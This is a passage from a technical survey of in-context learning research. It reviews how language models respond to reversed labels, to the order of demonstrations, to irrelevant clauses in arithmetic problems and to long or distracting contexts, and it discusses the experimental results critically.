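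Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, did better than PaLM when the labels were "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points at the smallest size. But no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance when the labels were reversed. This is consistent with instruction tuning making a model better at learning new mappings but also more reliant on the ordinary meaning of labels. Wei and colleagues used only 100 test questions per dataset, so small differences in their results mean little.

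Kossen and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about reversed rules. In their tests, performance levelled off when the demonstrations opposed the model's preferences from training, and they found no extra instructions that fully solved the problem. The two results differ less than they seem to. A model that scores 22.5% has overridden its training on most questions, but its score is still well above 9.7%.

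The levelling off is a problem for an exact Bayesian account. Suppose a model gives the usual label a probability of 90% under ordinary sentiment classification and 10% under the reversed task. Each reversed demonstration is then nine times more likely under the reversed task. Even if the prior odds of the reversed task were one in a million, seven demonstrations would make it the more probable task. A model that still resists the reversed labels after dozens of demonstrations either gives the reversed task no prior probability or treats the demonstrations as much weaker evidence than this calculation does.

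### How recognition and learning change with scale

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, compared recognition and learning in GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets. They used accuracy with random labels to measure recognition, and accuracy with abstract labels such as 0 and 1 to measure learning. They randomly reassigned the symbols to classes for each prompt because models associated "0" with negative sentiment.

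Accuracy with random labels was about the same at every model size and number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points with eight demonstrations. Accuracy with abstract labels was low in small models, however many demonstrations they got, and rose steeply as model size and the number of demonstrations increased. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with the real ones. Accuracy with abstract labels rose more slowly for entailment than for sentiment.

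The random-label condition measures more than recognition. A model that learns from pairs will also learn from bad ones, so in a larger model, more harm from the noise could cancel out better recognition and keep the line flat. The rise with abstract labels is stronger evidence, since neither the prompt nor the labels named the task.

This result also helps explain GPT-3's behaviour with reversed labels. The 175-billion-parameter model could learn that 1 meant positive but not that "negative" meant positive. Learning a mapping is evidently easier when the model has no preference than when it must replace a mapping it already has.

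Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, followed both abilities through pre-training and found that they competed. Stronger competition was correlated with worse in-context learning. Two small models, combined in an ensemble that adapted to both abilities, outperformed a single model with more than twice their parameters. The competition resembles the one Gibson and colleagues found between memorising and generalising circuits in two-layer transformers, but a correlation in language models doesn't show that the same circuits are responsible.

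A model given arbitrary labels such as "foo" may already know the classes they stand for. It could recognise sentiment classification from the reviews and learn only which label goes with which class. Kossen and colleagues therefore built a task from private messages between two of the paper's authors, which could not have been in the model's training data. The model had to identify which of them wrote each message. Llama 2 models did significantly better than guessing, and their performance improved with more demonstrations and with model size.

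This is good evidence of learning, because nothing in training could have linked these two people's habits to their names. But the models may already have known how to tell writers apart in general. Pan and colleagues make a similar point about their abstract labels: a model might handle them by matching the pattern to concepts from pre-training, which would be an advanced form of recognition. The recognition and learning accounts then differ mainly over whether to call the result a selected task with some details filled in or a new task built from familiar parts.

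### What survives of the 2022 result

The general claim that models ignore the link between inputs and labels was wrong, but random labels do reduce accuracy only slightly when models are small and demonstrations are few. Pan and colleagues found an insignificant gap between random and correct labels in small models given eight demonstrations. The later experiments also do not overturn the finding that the inputs, the label set and the presentation of inputs and labels in pairs contribute a great deal.

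In *Large Language Models Might Not Care What You Are Saying*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) added descriptions of how the examples had been selected to the prompts for a translation task. These descriptions improved translations in six language directions, but so did descriptions containing random nouns. Most of the gain therefore came from the layout of the prompt. The descriptions were about the choice of examples rather than what the model should do, so the result doesn't imply that a model would follow a nonsensical instruction as well as a sensible one.

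A broader test suggests that it would not, at least with few demonstrations. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, replaced the words of task instructions with random ones. Averaged over tasks and numbers of demonstrations, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was 57% with the real instructions and 32% with random words. For Mixtral, the figures were 48% and 44%. The gap closed with more demonstrations, up to 100 per prompt. This matches the Bayesian account's prediction that an instruction has a fixed effect while the evidence from demonstrations keeps growing.

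### Three biases and a correction

Reordering demonstrations leaves every input-label pair correct, but it can still change the answers. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021) is the standard reference for this effect. In the same year, Zhao and colleagues described three biases that help to explain it:

- **Majority-label bias.** The model favours the label that appears most often in the demonstrations.
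- **Recency bias.** The model favours labels near the end of the prompt.
- **Common-token bias.** The model favours labels that are common words in its training text.

Reordering the demonstrations directly affects only recency bias, but majority label bias and common token bias also push the model towards a label regardless of the input. Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, estimates that push by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", after the same demonstrations. It then divides each label's probability for the real input by its probability for "N/A", and rescales the results to add up to 1.

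Suppose the prompt contains two positive and two negative reviews, and the new input is "I walked out after an hour." With the positive reviews last, the model assigns "positive" a probability of 80% when the input is "N/A" and 60% when it is the new review, so it answers wrongly. Calibration divides each label's probability for the new review by its probability for "N/A", which gives 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 for "positive" and 0.40/0.20 = 2 for "negative". After these values are rescaled to sum to 1, "positive" has 0.75/2.75, or 27%, and the answer is correct. The table adds the opposite order; the numbers for both orders are invented.

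| Order of demonstrations | "Positive" for "N/A" | "Positive" for the review | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews last | 80% | 60% | 27% |
| Negative reviews last | 40% | 20% | 27% |

The two orders agree after calibration because the order in this example shifted the log-odds of every input by the same amount. If a bad order also made the model worse at telling good reviews from bad ones, calibration could not fix that. Calibration also relies on "N/A" being neutral, and a film review that reads "N/A" might suggest a negative opinion. Batch calibration, described in the previous section, uses real inputs instead, but needs a fairly balanced batch.

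When *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* applied contextual calibration to its label experiments, accuracy generally rose and sensitivity to wrong labels fell. Some of the accuracy lost to wrong labels therefore probably comes from a general bias towards one label, rather than from the model learning a false rule.

### Moving the whole block of demonstrations

Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved a block of five demonstrations around the prompt without changing their order. They placed the block at the start or end of the system prompt, which holds general instructions, or at the start or end of the user's message. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on eight tasks.

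On average, demonstrations at the start of the system prompt worked best. On MMLU, they raised accuracy by 18 points over a prompt with no demonstrations. Putting them at the end of the user's message, after the question, was usually worst. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AG News, moving the demonstrations changed up to 45.5% of predictions. The paper gives the largest effect on accuracy as 20 points in one passage and 50 in another, so that figure is unreliable.

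Larger models' answers usually changed less when the demonstrations moved, with exceptions. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, moving the demonstrations from the very start to the very end lowered the share of predictions that improved from 42% to 11% in Llama 3 3B, but raised it from 21.5% to 88% in Llama 3 70B. For summaries, nearly every prediction changed when the demonstrations came last. But a summary counted as changed if its overlap with the reference moved by more than 0.05, so many of those changes may have been small differences in wording.

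Early demonstrations did better than late ones, but this doesn't necessarily contradict recency bias, which is about which demonstrations within a block count most. The worst position in this study put the demonstrations between the question and the model's answer, so the last thing before the answer was a demonstration of a different question. That doesn't explain the smaller differences between positions before the question, where the change from system prompt to user message may also have played a part.

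### What order says about the learning algorithm

The Bayesian learner in the earlier worked examples gives the same answers whatever the order of the demonstrations, and so does gradient descent on all the demonstrations at once. A model whose answers change with the order of its demonstrations is therefore not running either algorithm exactly.

Kossen and colleagues found a systematic order effect. When they changed the rule linking inputs to labels partway through the prompt, the models relied more on the examples closest to the question. Gradient descent that updates after each example would also favor recent examples, as would a Bayesian learner whose prior allows for occasional changes in the task. Such a prior is reasonable for a model trained on documents, where the most recent paragraph usually predicts the next sentence better than the first paragraph does. Order effects therefore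 count against Bayesian accounts that treat demonstrations as exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally probable, but not against all Bayesian accounts. Xie and colleagues' model doesn't treat demonstrations as exchangeable, and their small transformers were also sensitive to order.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, take up a related property of exchangeable learners. Such a learner's current prediction equals the average of its next predictions, weighted by how likely it thinks each next observation is:

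p(heads) = p(heads)·p(heads | another head) + p(tails)·p(heads | another tail)

Predictions with this property form a martingale. Suppose a coin has landed heads twice in three tosses, and the learner began with every bias equally likely. Its probability of heads is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6. Another head would raise this to 4/6, and a tail would lower it to 3/6. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, which equals the current prediction. If a model instead moved to 0.75 after a head and 0.55 after a tail, the average would be 0.67. Its predictions would drift towards heads even if the tosses were sampled from those predictions instead of real data.

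A clear violation, like the one *AutoElicit* cites, shows that the model is not an exact exchangeable Bayesian learner. No trained network will satisfy an equation exactly, so how much a violation matters depends on its size.

Passing the test would prove less than failing it, because a learner can pass and still depend heavily on the order of the data. One example is a learner that always moves its predicted probability of heads halfway towards the latest outcome, counting a head as 1 and a tail as 0. From 0.6, it goes to 0.8 after a head and 0.3 after a tail. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, so it passes. But starting from 0.5, it reaches 0.375 after a head and then a tail, and 0.625 after a tail and then a head. Shuffling the data would reveal this dependence on order, so the two tests are best used together.

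A defender of the Bayesian account could attribute the effects of order to the architecture. Most transformers receive information about each token's position, and in the models discussed here a demonstration's vectors depend only on the text before it. The model therefore processes the first and last demonstrations differently, even if training favoured treating them alike. Its predictions might still come close to the Bayesian answer when averaged over many orders, which researchers could test. But users normally get an answer from one order, and even if this defence is right, that answer can be wrong because of how the demonstrations happened to be arranged.

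### A hundred demonstrations

Most of the experiments above used natural language, where a model can use what it already knows. De Wynter avoided this with nine artificial tasks, such as checking whether a binary string has an even number of zeros. He gave GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE between 0 and 100 demonstrations, and collected 1.89 million predictions from each model. Because 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, a model that had learned a task perfectly would score 95%.

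For each task, the table gives the accuracy with the best prompt and number of demonstrations, averaged over the models, and the best result from a conventional method such as a decision tree.

| Task | Language models | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% | 87% |
| Check a vending machine's final balance | 81% | 84% |
| Check for an even number of zeros | 80% | 95% |
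| Check the result of stack operations | 73% | 72% |
| Check whether one string reverses another | 61% | 72% |

The comparison is unfair to the language models because the conventional methods were trained on 2,000 examples. Accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 demonstrations in most tasks, far more than the handful in a typical few-shot prompt. Part of the improvement probably came from following the output format rather than learning the rule. De Wynter counted unreadable answers as wrong, and with two demonstrations and no instructions, average accuracy on five yes-or-no tasks was 9–22%, well below guessing.

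Shuffling the demonstrations made little difference on average. He overstates this result when he takes it as evidence against earlier reports of order sensitivity, because an average over many tasks and prompts can stay the same while some orders help and others hurt. The spread in results across several fixed orders would measure order sensitivity better. A real fall in sensitivity would still be unsurprising with 100 demonstrations, since each one contributes less.

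Accuracy fell when the test inputs came from a different distribution than the demonstrations. It fell about three times as steeply with chain-of-thought prompts, which ask for intermediate steps, as with ordinary instructions. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense but not a robust form of it. This conclusion depends on his demanding definition. In the standard theory of learnability, test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, while his version requires low error on other distributions too. The conventional methods, including decision trees, also got worse on shifted inputs in every task except the one about even numbers of zeros, so they don't learn robustly by this standard either.

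He left out reasoning models because users can't control their intermediate steps. He predicts that they would do better but remain brittle on shifted inputs and complex tasks. None of these label and order experiments tested a model released in 2026. Reversed labels would be an especially informative test for a current reasoning model, because it could identify the reversal in its intermediate steps before either following the labels or ignoring them.

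## Irrelevant sentences in reasoning problems

An irrelevant sentence can appear inside the question itself, whereas wrong labels and reordered demonstrations change the examples before it. In a problem with several steps, the model then has to select which facts to use. If it uses an irrelevant fact, it may be matching surface patterns in the text instead of working out what the problem requires. Using that fact may also be a sensible guess, because school problems rarely include facts the solver doesn't need.

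### The GSM-IC benchmark

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built a benchmark called GSM-IC from the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. They chose 100 problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and inserted one irrelevant sentence before the question in each. They varied the sentence in three ways:

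- **Topic.** In a problem about fairground tickets, the sentence might describe someone's ride to the bus station, or it might give a shoe size.
- **Person.** It mentioned either a relative or neighbour of somebody in the problem, or an unconnected name.
- **Number.** Its number was either within a factor of ten of one already in the problem or outside that range.

The combinations gave 58,052 problems, of which the researchers tested a sample of 4,000. The table shows results for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. Least-to-most prompting has the model split a problem into smaller questions before solving it. Self-consistency picks the most common answer among 20 sampled solutions.

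| Method | Original problems | With irrelevant sentence | Problems solved in every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0% | 72.4% | 6% |
| Least-to-most | 94.0% | 77.5% | 18% |
| Writing a program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 5% |
| Chain of thought, self-consistency | 96.0% | 88.1% | 30% |
| Least-to-most, self-consistency | 99.0% | 93.4% | 45% |

The last column is a strict measure because a model must solve every version of a problem, and the sample had about 40 versions of each. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all 40 only 13% of the time.

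The researchers' choice of problems probably exaggerates the losses. With the same chain-of-thought prompt, the model solved only 60% of a broader set of GSM8K problems, so the 95% is partly a result of selecting problems it had already solved. Some of those successes may have depended on the exact wording, in which case any added sentence would have lowered the score. GSM-IC has no control with a harmless added sentence to check for this.

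Comparing kinds of irrelevant sentence avoids this problem. With chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy was 63% when the sentence was on the problem's topic and 81% when it was not. Accuracy was about 8 points lower when the sentence mentioned a person connected to the problem than when it mentioned an unconnected one, and about 4 points lower when it contained a number similar in size to those in the problem than when the number was very different. Both explanations predict that more closely related sentences lower accuracy more, because a sentence about the right people and subject resembles a useful premise whether the model is matching patterns or guessing what the writer intended.

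### Three wrong answers to one problem

In one of the problems, a bar of soap costs Maria $8 and lasts two months, and the question asks how much she will spend on soap in a year. She needs 12/2 = 6 bars, so the answer is $48. The irrelevant sentence concerns Maria's neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. With least-to-most prompting, the model reasoned as follows:

1. Maria buys a new bar of soap every 10 months.
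2. She therefore spends $8 × 10 = $80 every 10 months.
3. She therefore spends $80 × 12 = $960 a year.

The first step could come from assuming the 10 months must matter, though it also requires confusing Maria with her neighbour. The other two steps are wrong on any reading. If Maria bought one bar every 10 months, she would spend $8 × 12/10 = $9.60 a year.

The other methods gave wrong answers without using the 10. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96, ignoring that each bar lasts two months. The program multiplied 2 by 12 to get 24 bars and returned $192. An expectation that every fact matters can't explain these two errors, because both solutions left out the irrelevant fact and the first also left out a relevant one.

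### Warnings, filtering and majority votes

If the model is only making a reasonable assumption about the problem, telling it that the assumption may be false should help. Shi and colleagues added an instruction to feel free to ignore irrelevant information, which raised chain-of-thought accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8% and recovered about a quarter of the loss. Using a demonstration that contained an irrelevant sentence and a solution that ignored it raised accuracy similarly, to 76.8%.

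The instruction to ignore irrelevant text didn't help every model. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) reports no consistent gain from it on GSM-IC with LLaMA-2-70B-chat. But accuracy rose by 10 to 12 points when the model first extracted the relevant parts of the problem and then solved it using only those parts. The model could often identify the irrelevant sentence as a separate task, but not while solving the problem. This makes it unlikely that the model had considered the sentence and judged it relevant.

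Results with self-consistency also suggest that much of the loss on GSM-IC comes from instability rather than a firm but mistaken interpretation. With a majority vote over 20 sampled solutions, the irrelevant sentence lowered the accuracy of chain-of-thought prompting by 8 points instead of 23. For 99.7% of the problems, at least one of the 20 solutions was correct. If the model had consistently treated the sentence as relevant, most samples should have repeated the mistake, and the vote would have preserved it.

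### The NoOp test and the claim about reasoning

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) used clauses that look more relevant. It turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, then added "No-Op" ("no operation") clauses, which suggest a calculation but don't affect the answer. In the paper's best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

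| Model | Without the clause | With the clause | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.6% | 18.6% | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that language models turn statements into operations without understanding them. They hypothesise that the models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead reproduce solution steps from their training data.

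The paper's best support for this is that demonstrations helped little. In one test, the prompt held eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause. The model only had to follow the same steps with new numbers, yet accuracy in the main comparison hardly changed. Some weaker models did improve a lot, which the paper notes but does not explain. In another test, the demonstrations were eight different NoOp problems with solutions that ignored the clause. Llama 3 8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

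*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports more mixed results for the older Llama 2 models when demonstrations contain irrelevant numbers. The effect did not vary consistently with model size on simple problems, but larger models were better at separating relevant quantities from irrelevant ones on complex problems.

The claim about reasoning goes beyond what these results show. Mirzadeh and colleagues themselves suggest that the models' training problems contained only necessary information. A model trained on such problems would learn, correctly for those problems, that every number is needed. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, it would start with a strong prior against surplus facts. Its errors on NoOp would then come from a false expectation about the problem, and it could still be reasoning correctly from that expectation.

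### What a reader may reasonably expect

*Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math* (Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues, 2024) argues that people write mathematics for other people, so readers bring conventions to it that go beyond the symbols. The paper is not a reply to the NoOp test, but on this view a logically unnecessary remark can still affect how a reader should interpret a problem, and some apparent brittleness in models is sensitivity to what writers normally mean.

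GPT-4o picks up at least one such convention. When it wrote word problems from equations and then recovered equations from those problems, it produced the original arrangement 52% of the time and the reversed but equivalent arrangement 0.2% of the time. This shows that the wording carried information about how the equation was arranged. It doesn't show that this sensitivity causes errors on problems with surplus facts.

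The defence works better for some clauses than for others. One NoOp question is how much more 10 loaves at $9 each cost than 10 muffins at $3 each, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini subtracted the donated items and answered $39. In ordinary English, a condition attached to a question usually affects the answer, so a reader could reasonably think the writer wanted the cost of the remaining items. The defence is much weaker for the kiwi problem. A reader might expect the remark about size to matter, but small kiwis are still kiwis, so no sensible reading of the question excludes them from the total.

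A third example falls between the first two. The problem gives the current prices of supplies Liam buys and asks what he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The word "assuming" makes the 10% figure seem relevant, but the figure applies only to last year's prices. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

People make similar mistakes. Boguraev and colleagues cite research on children who learn to add up all the numbers whenever a problem says "in total". Students who first work out the situation and then plan a calculation solve more problems than those who go straight from keywords to operations. So even if a model learned this habit from school problems, the habit can still be a shallow shortcut and a poor way to read.

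Shi and colleagues also cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information lowered the accuracy of some children and even adults. But neither they nor Mirzadeh and colleagues gave their own problems to people, so the claim that the errors reveal a lack of understanding has no human baseline. We can't tell whether GPT-4o's 32-point loss is larger than a student's would be.

### Separating the number from the suggestion

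A NoOp clause makes the problem longer, adds a number and suggests an operation. Qu and Gomes separated these effects in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (September 2026). Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their NoOp problems, so Qu and Gomes had Claude Opus 4.7 propose new clauses and chose among them by hand. They then wrote neutral clauses of the same length, with and without the same numbers. For the kiwi problem, a neutral clause with a number might mention that Oliver was working in row five.

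| Added clause | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 85.9% |
| Neutral, no digits | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Neutral, same numbers as NoOp | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| NoOp | 78.0% | 55.6% |
| A clause that requires one more step | 91.2% | 76.1% |

These results are all with step-by-step working, and the extra length made almost no difference. Including a number lowered Llama's score by about 4 points, and suggesting an operation lowered it by another 12. A clause that did require an extra operation lowered it by only 4, so the larger loss from NoOp did not come from an inability to handle a longer calculation. The model mostly erred in selecting which operations to use, and Qu and Gomes trace this to attention heads in the layers where it appears to make that selection. They argue that the model has an orderly procedure with one weak stage, which is a more modest conclusion than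 a general absence of reasoning.

The neutral clauses help to separate the two explanations. A reader who expects the text to be relevant has some reason to use a fact that suggests a calculation, but very little reason to use a row number. A model using a shortcut that puts every number into the calculation would lose accuracy in both cases. The losses from neutral clauses, 4 points in Llama and 7 points in Gemma, therefore favour the shortcut explanation, while the larger additional loss from NoOp clauses fits either explanation.

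The size of the NoOp loss depends heavily on how researchers construct the test. Gemma-2-9B lost 57 points in Mirzadeh and colleagues' experiment but 30 in this one, which used different clauses and prompts. In both experiments, the researchers looked for clauses likely to mislead a model, so neither figure estimates the loss from a typical irrelevant remark.

### More distractors and training on them

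Problems outside a classroom may contain many irrelevant facts. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used problems built so that the number of irrelevant facts could be controlled. Each problem is represented as a graph whose points are quantities and whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. One path through the graph leads to the answer, and anything off that path is a distractor.

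Yang and colleagues tested ordinary language models with five demonstrations and checked each step of the working. On problems with five steps, raising the number of distractors from one to 15 lowered the share of fully correct solutions from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta, a model from xAI, and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. The accuracy of final answers fell less, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the fixed answer format that the demonstrations taught. The problems also used only the remainders after division by 5, so a model with the wrong working could still reach the right answer by luck about one time in five.

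They report that the error rate grows with the number of distractors m roughly as

E ∝ m^δ

and that for Grok-3-Beta δ rises from 0.11 for two-step problems to 0.49 for five-step ones. The second value can't describe the step scores above. It implies that 15 distractors produce 15^0.49 ≈ 3.8 times as many errors as one, whereas the error rate rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4. The finding that distractors do more harm in longer problems may still be right, but the exponents are unreliable as a measure of how much more.

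Yang and colleagues also trained models on problems with many distractors. The models became more accurate on new problems, including kinds not in the training data, which supports the view that ordinary training problems partly cause the difficulty. Mirzadeh and colleagues had doubted that training would solve it, but their fine-tuning experiment used problems with extra necessary steps, not irrelevant clauses.

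### Longer reasoning

Reasoning can help a model disregard an irrelevant sentence, but it can also lead the model to use that sentence in its answer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions that need almost no reasoning and whose answer was always 2. A prompt might say that you have an apple and an orange, add several mathematical statements such as probabilities, and ask how many fruits you have.

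With little or no reasoning, the models were almost always right. As the researchers requested more reasoning, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%, or to about 80% when the distractors were pieces of Python code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable with the mathematical distractors, though o3 also tended to reason more briefly.

In a second test, the researchers let the models choose how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its answers got longer. The extra reasoning may not have caused the errors, because a model that is already confused may write more. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy didn't fall this way when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves. The evidence that longer reasoning does harm is therefore stronger for Claude Opus 4, which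 got worse in both tests.

The written reasoning often started with the distractors, moved towards the simple answer and then returned to the distractors. Gema and colleagues found that the models tried to use all the information in the prompt, and they say this may be desirable. That is close to the argument from expected relevance. But another result looks more like a response to familiar wording. When the researchers framed the counting question as a famous paradox, o3 did better with more distractors. They think the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise, so o3 stopped treating the question as difficult.

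*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the ranking by length on four benchmarks outside school arithmetic. Without distractors, longer reasoning was associated with higher accuracy on two benchmarks and lower accuracy on the other two. With distractors, it was associated with lower accuracy on all four, for every model tested. The distractors caused more wrong answers and made the models use more tokens. The ranking has the same weakness as the DeepSeek-R1 result, since a difficult question can cause both longer reasoning and wrong answers.

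The losses have shrunk on the original kind of test. Gema and colleagues found that reasoning models from 2025 stayed highly accurate on GSM-IC even when they reasoned at length. In *DAGGER* (2026), which added harder distractors to arithmetic problems, reasoning models did much better than standard ones but still lost 14 to 20 points. They also used about five times as many tokens as the standard models, though that figure doesn't show how much the distractors themselves increased token use. *DAGGER* and *Lost in the Noise* both date from January 2026, and the later studies by Qu and Gomes and on Llama 2 used models from 2024 or earlier. None of them tested the frontier models released since January 2026, so it remains open whether a clause like the one about small kiwis still misleads the best current systems.

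## Irrelevant passages in long and retrieved contexts

A retrieval system usually adds several passages to a question. If accuracy then falls, the cause could be the extra length, the position of the useful passage, passages on the same topic that lack the answer, or passages on unrelated topics. To isolate one of these causes, an experiment has to hold the others as constant as possible.

| Possible cause | What changes | What stays the same |
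|---|---|---|
| Length | The amount of blank text before the evidence | The evidence, the question and the distance between them |
| Position of the evidence | The order of the passages | The passages themselves |
| Related passages without the answer | Related passages replace unrelated ones | The number of passages and the position of the evidence |
| Unrelated text | Unrelated prose replaces blank text | The length and the position of the evidence |

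### Attention dilution

The softmax gives a simple reason to expect harm from length, because a head's shares of attention must add up to 1 however many tokens it scores. If one relevant token scores 5 and the other n − 1 tokens score 0, the relevant token's share is

a = e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1)

Since e⁵ is about 148, the share falls from 60% (148/247) with 100 tokens to 1.5% with 10,000. This fall is called attention dilution. The share also depends heavily on the other tokens' scores.

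| Tokens in the prompt | Scores of the other tokens | Share of the relevant token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | All 0 | 60% |
| 100 | One scores 5, the rest 0 | 38% |
| 100 | Four score 5, the rest 0 | 18% |
| 10,000 | All 0 | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | All −5 | 69% |

Trained models need not follow the simple version, because training sets the attention scores. A head loses little at 10,000 tokens if it learns to score filler at −5 or to raise the relevant token's score from 5 to 9.6. Evidence also usually spans several tokens, and only some of a model's many heads have to find it. Even a small share of attention can be enough if the vectors from the filler contribute little or cancel out. Kukreja and colleagues' intrusion heads did lose support for the answer partly in the way the simple version predicts, but much of the loss had other causes.

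The table also suggests that how strongly irrelevant tokens compete for attention should matter more than how many there are. One extra token that scores 5 takes as much attention as 148 tokens that score 0, so a short passage that resembles the evidence could do more harm than pages of text that doesn't.

### Length when the model can still find the evidence

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate the effect of context length from the difficulty of finding the evidence. They split short problems into evidence and a question, and inserted filler between the two. The problems came from GSM8K, MMLU, HumanEval and a task that lists 50 variables and asks for the sum of three. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and question word for word.

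Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly with 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, yet its accuracy on the problems fell by 24%. Accuracy still fell when whitespace replaced the essays, but by less, so unrelated prose does some harm beyond its length. On addition problems, Llama lost 59 points with about 7,000 tokens of essays and 48 points with 30,000 tokens of whitespace.

The researchers then put the whitespace before the evidence, so that the evidence stayed next to the question. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral-7B. This test isolates the effect of length better than their others, but some of the loss could come from the fact that tens of thousands of consecutive spaces are unlike most training text.

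In the last version, they put filler between the evidence and the question again but blocked the model from attending to it.

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | 97% | 47% | 66% | 32% |
| GSM8K | 86% | 67% | 65% | 49% |
| MMLU | 63% | 42% | 54% | 42% |
| HumanEval | 57% | 7% | 35% | 27% |

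Dilution can't explain these losses, because masked tokens receive no attention. The masked prompt differs from the short prompt only in the distance between the evidence and the question. Du and colleagues link the losses to a bias towards certain positions that models learn in training. On HumanEval, masking lowered Llama's score by 50 points and whitespace by only 19, so the gap alone can do more harm than a gap filled with whitespace.

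"Perfect retrieval" also needs a qualification, because the models recited the evidence when asked to but not before solving the problem. A model can find a fact on request and still fail to look it up during a calculation. In one example with 25,000 spaces, the model wrote that x2 equals 100 and then, three steps later, that it did not have the value of x2.

Du and colleagues had Mistral copy out the relevant evidence, then gave it a new, short prompt with only that evidence and the question. When the original prompt included about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this method raised GSM8K accuracy from 36% to 67%. It also raised accuracy from 71% to 76% without filler, so shortening the prompt explains most of the gain but perhaps not all of it.

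Larger commercial models did better. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace between the evidence and the question, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K, 1 on MMLU and none on the sums, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on GSM8K. The effect of length alone therefore differs between models.

### Evidence that competition matters more than length

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes Du and colleagues' conclusion. It tested five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on retrieval. With neutral filler, four stayed between 97% and 100% accurate up to 4,000 tokens, and one of these, Qwen2.5-1.5B, stayed in that range up to 32,000. Among prompts of equal length, the drop in accuracy depended on what the prompt contained and how much attention the models still gave the evidence.

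The paper measures this with a*, the attention weight on the evidence. Across 126,473 trials, log(1/a*) explained 35–58% of the variance in loss, compared with 2–8% for the logarithm of length. This fits the softmax prediction that length matters mainly when the added text receives high attention scores. It doesn't prove that low attention causes the errors, since a model that failed to recognise the evidence for some other reason would also attend to it less.

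The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* measured whether models could find a fact, and Du and colleagues also found that models could mostly still do this in long filler. The large losses in Du and colleagues' tests came when the model had to calculate or reason with what it found. Good retrieval by very small models from 4,000 tokens of neutral text is weak evidence about whether larger models can reason over 30,000.

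*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) provides separate evidence that longer prompts do not always make models perform worse. It tested models on prompts with many items to process at once. With the number of items fixed, padding each item with irrelevant text more than doubled the average prompt length, but success rates stayed about the same. Models did worse when they had more items to process.

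### The position of the evidence

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) kept the length of the prompt the same and changed only the order of its passages. Each prompt held 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer to a question. The others were the most relevant passages a search system could find that did not contain the answer. The researchers moved the answer passage from the start to the end of the list.

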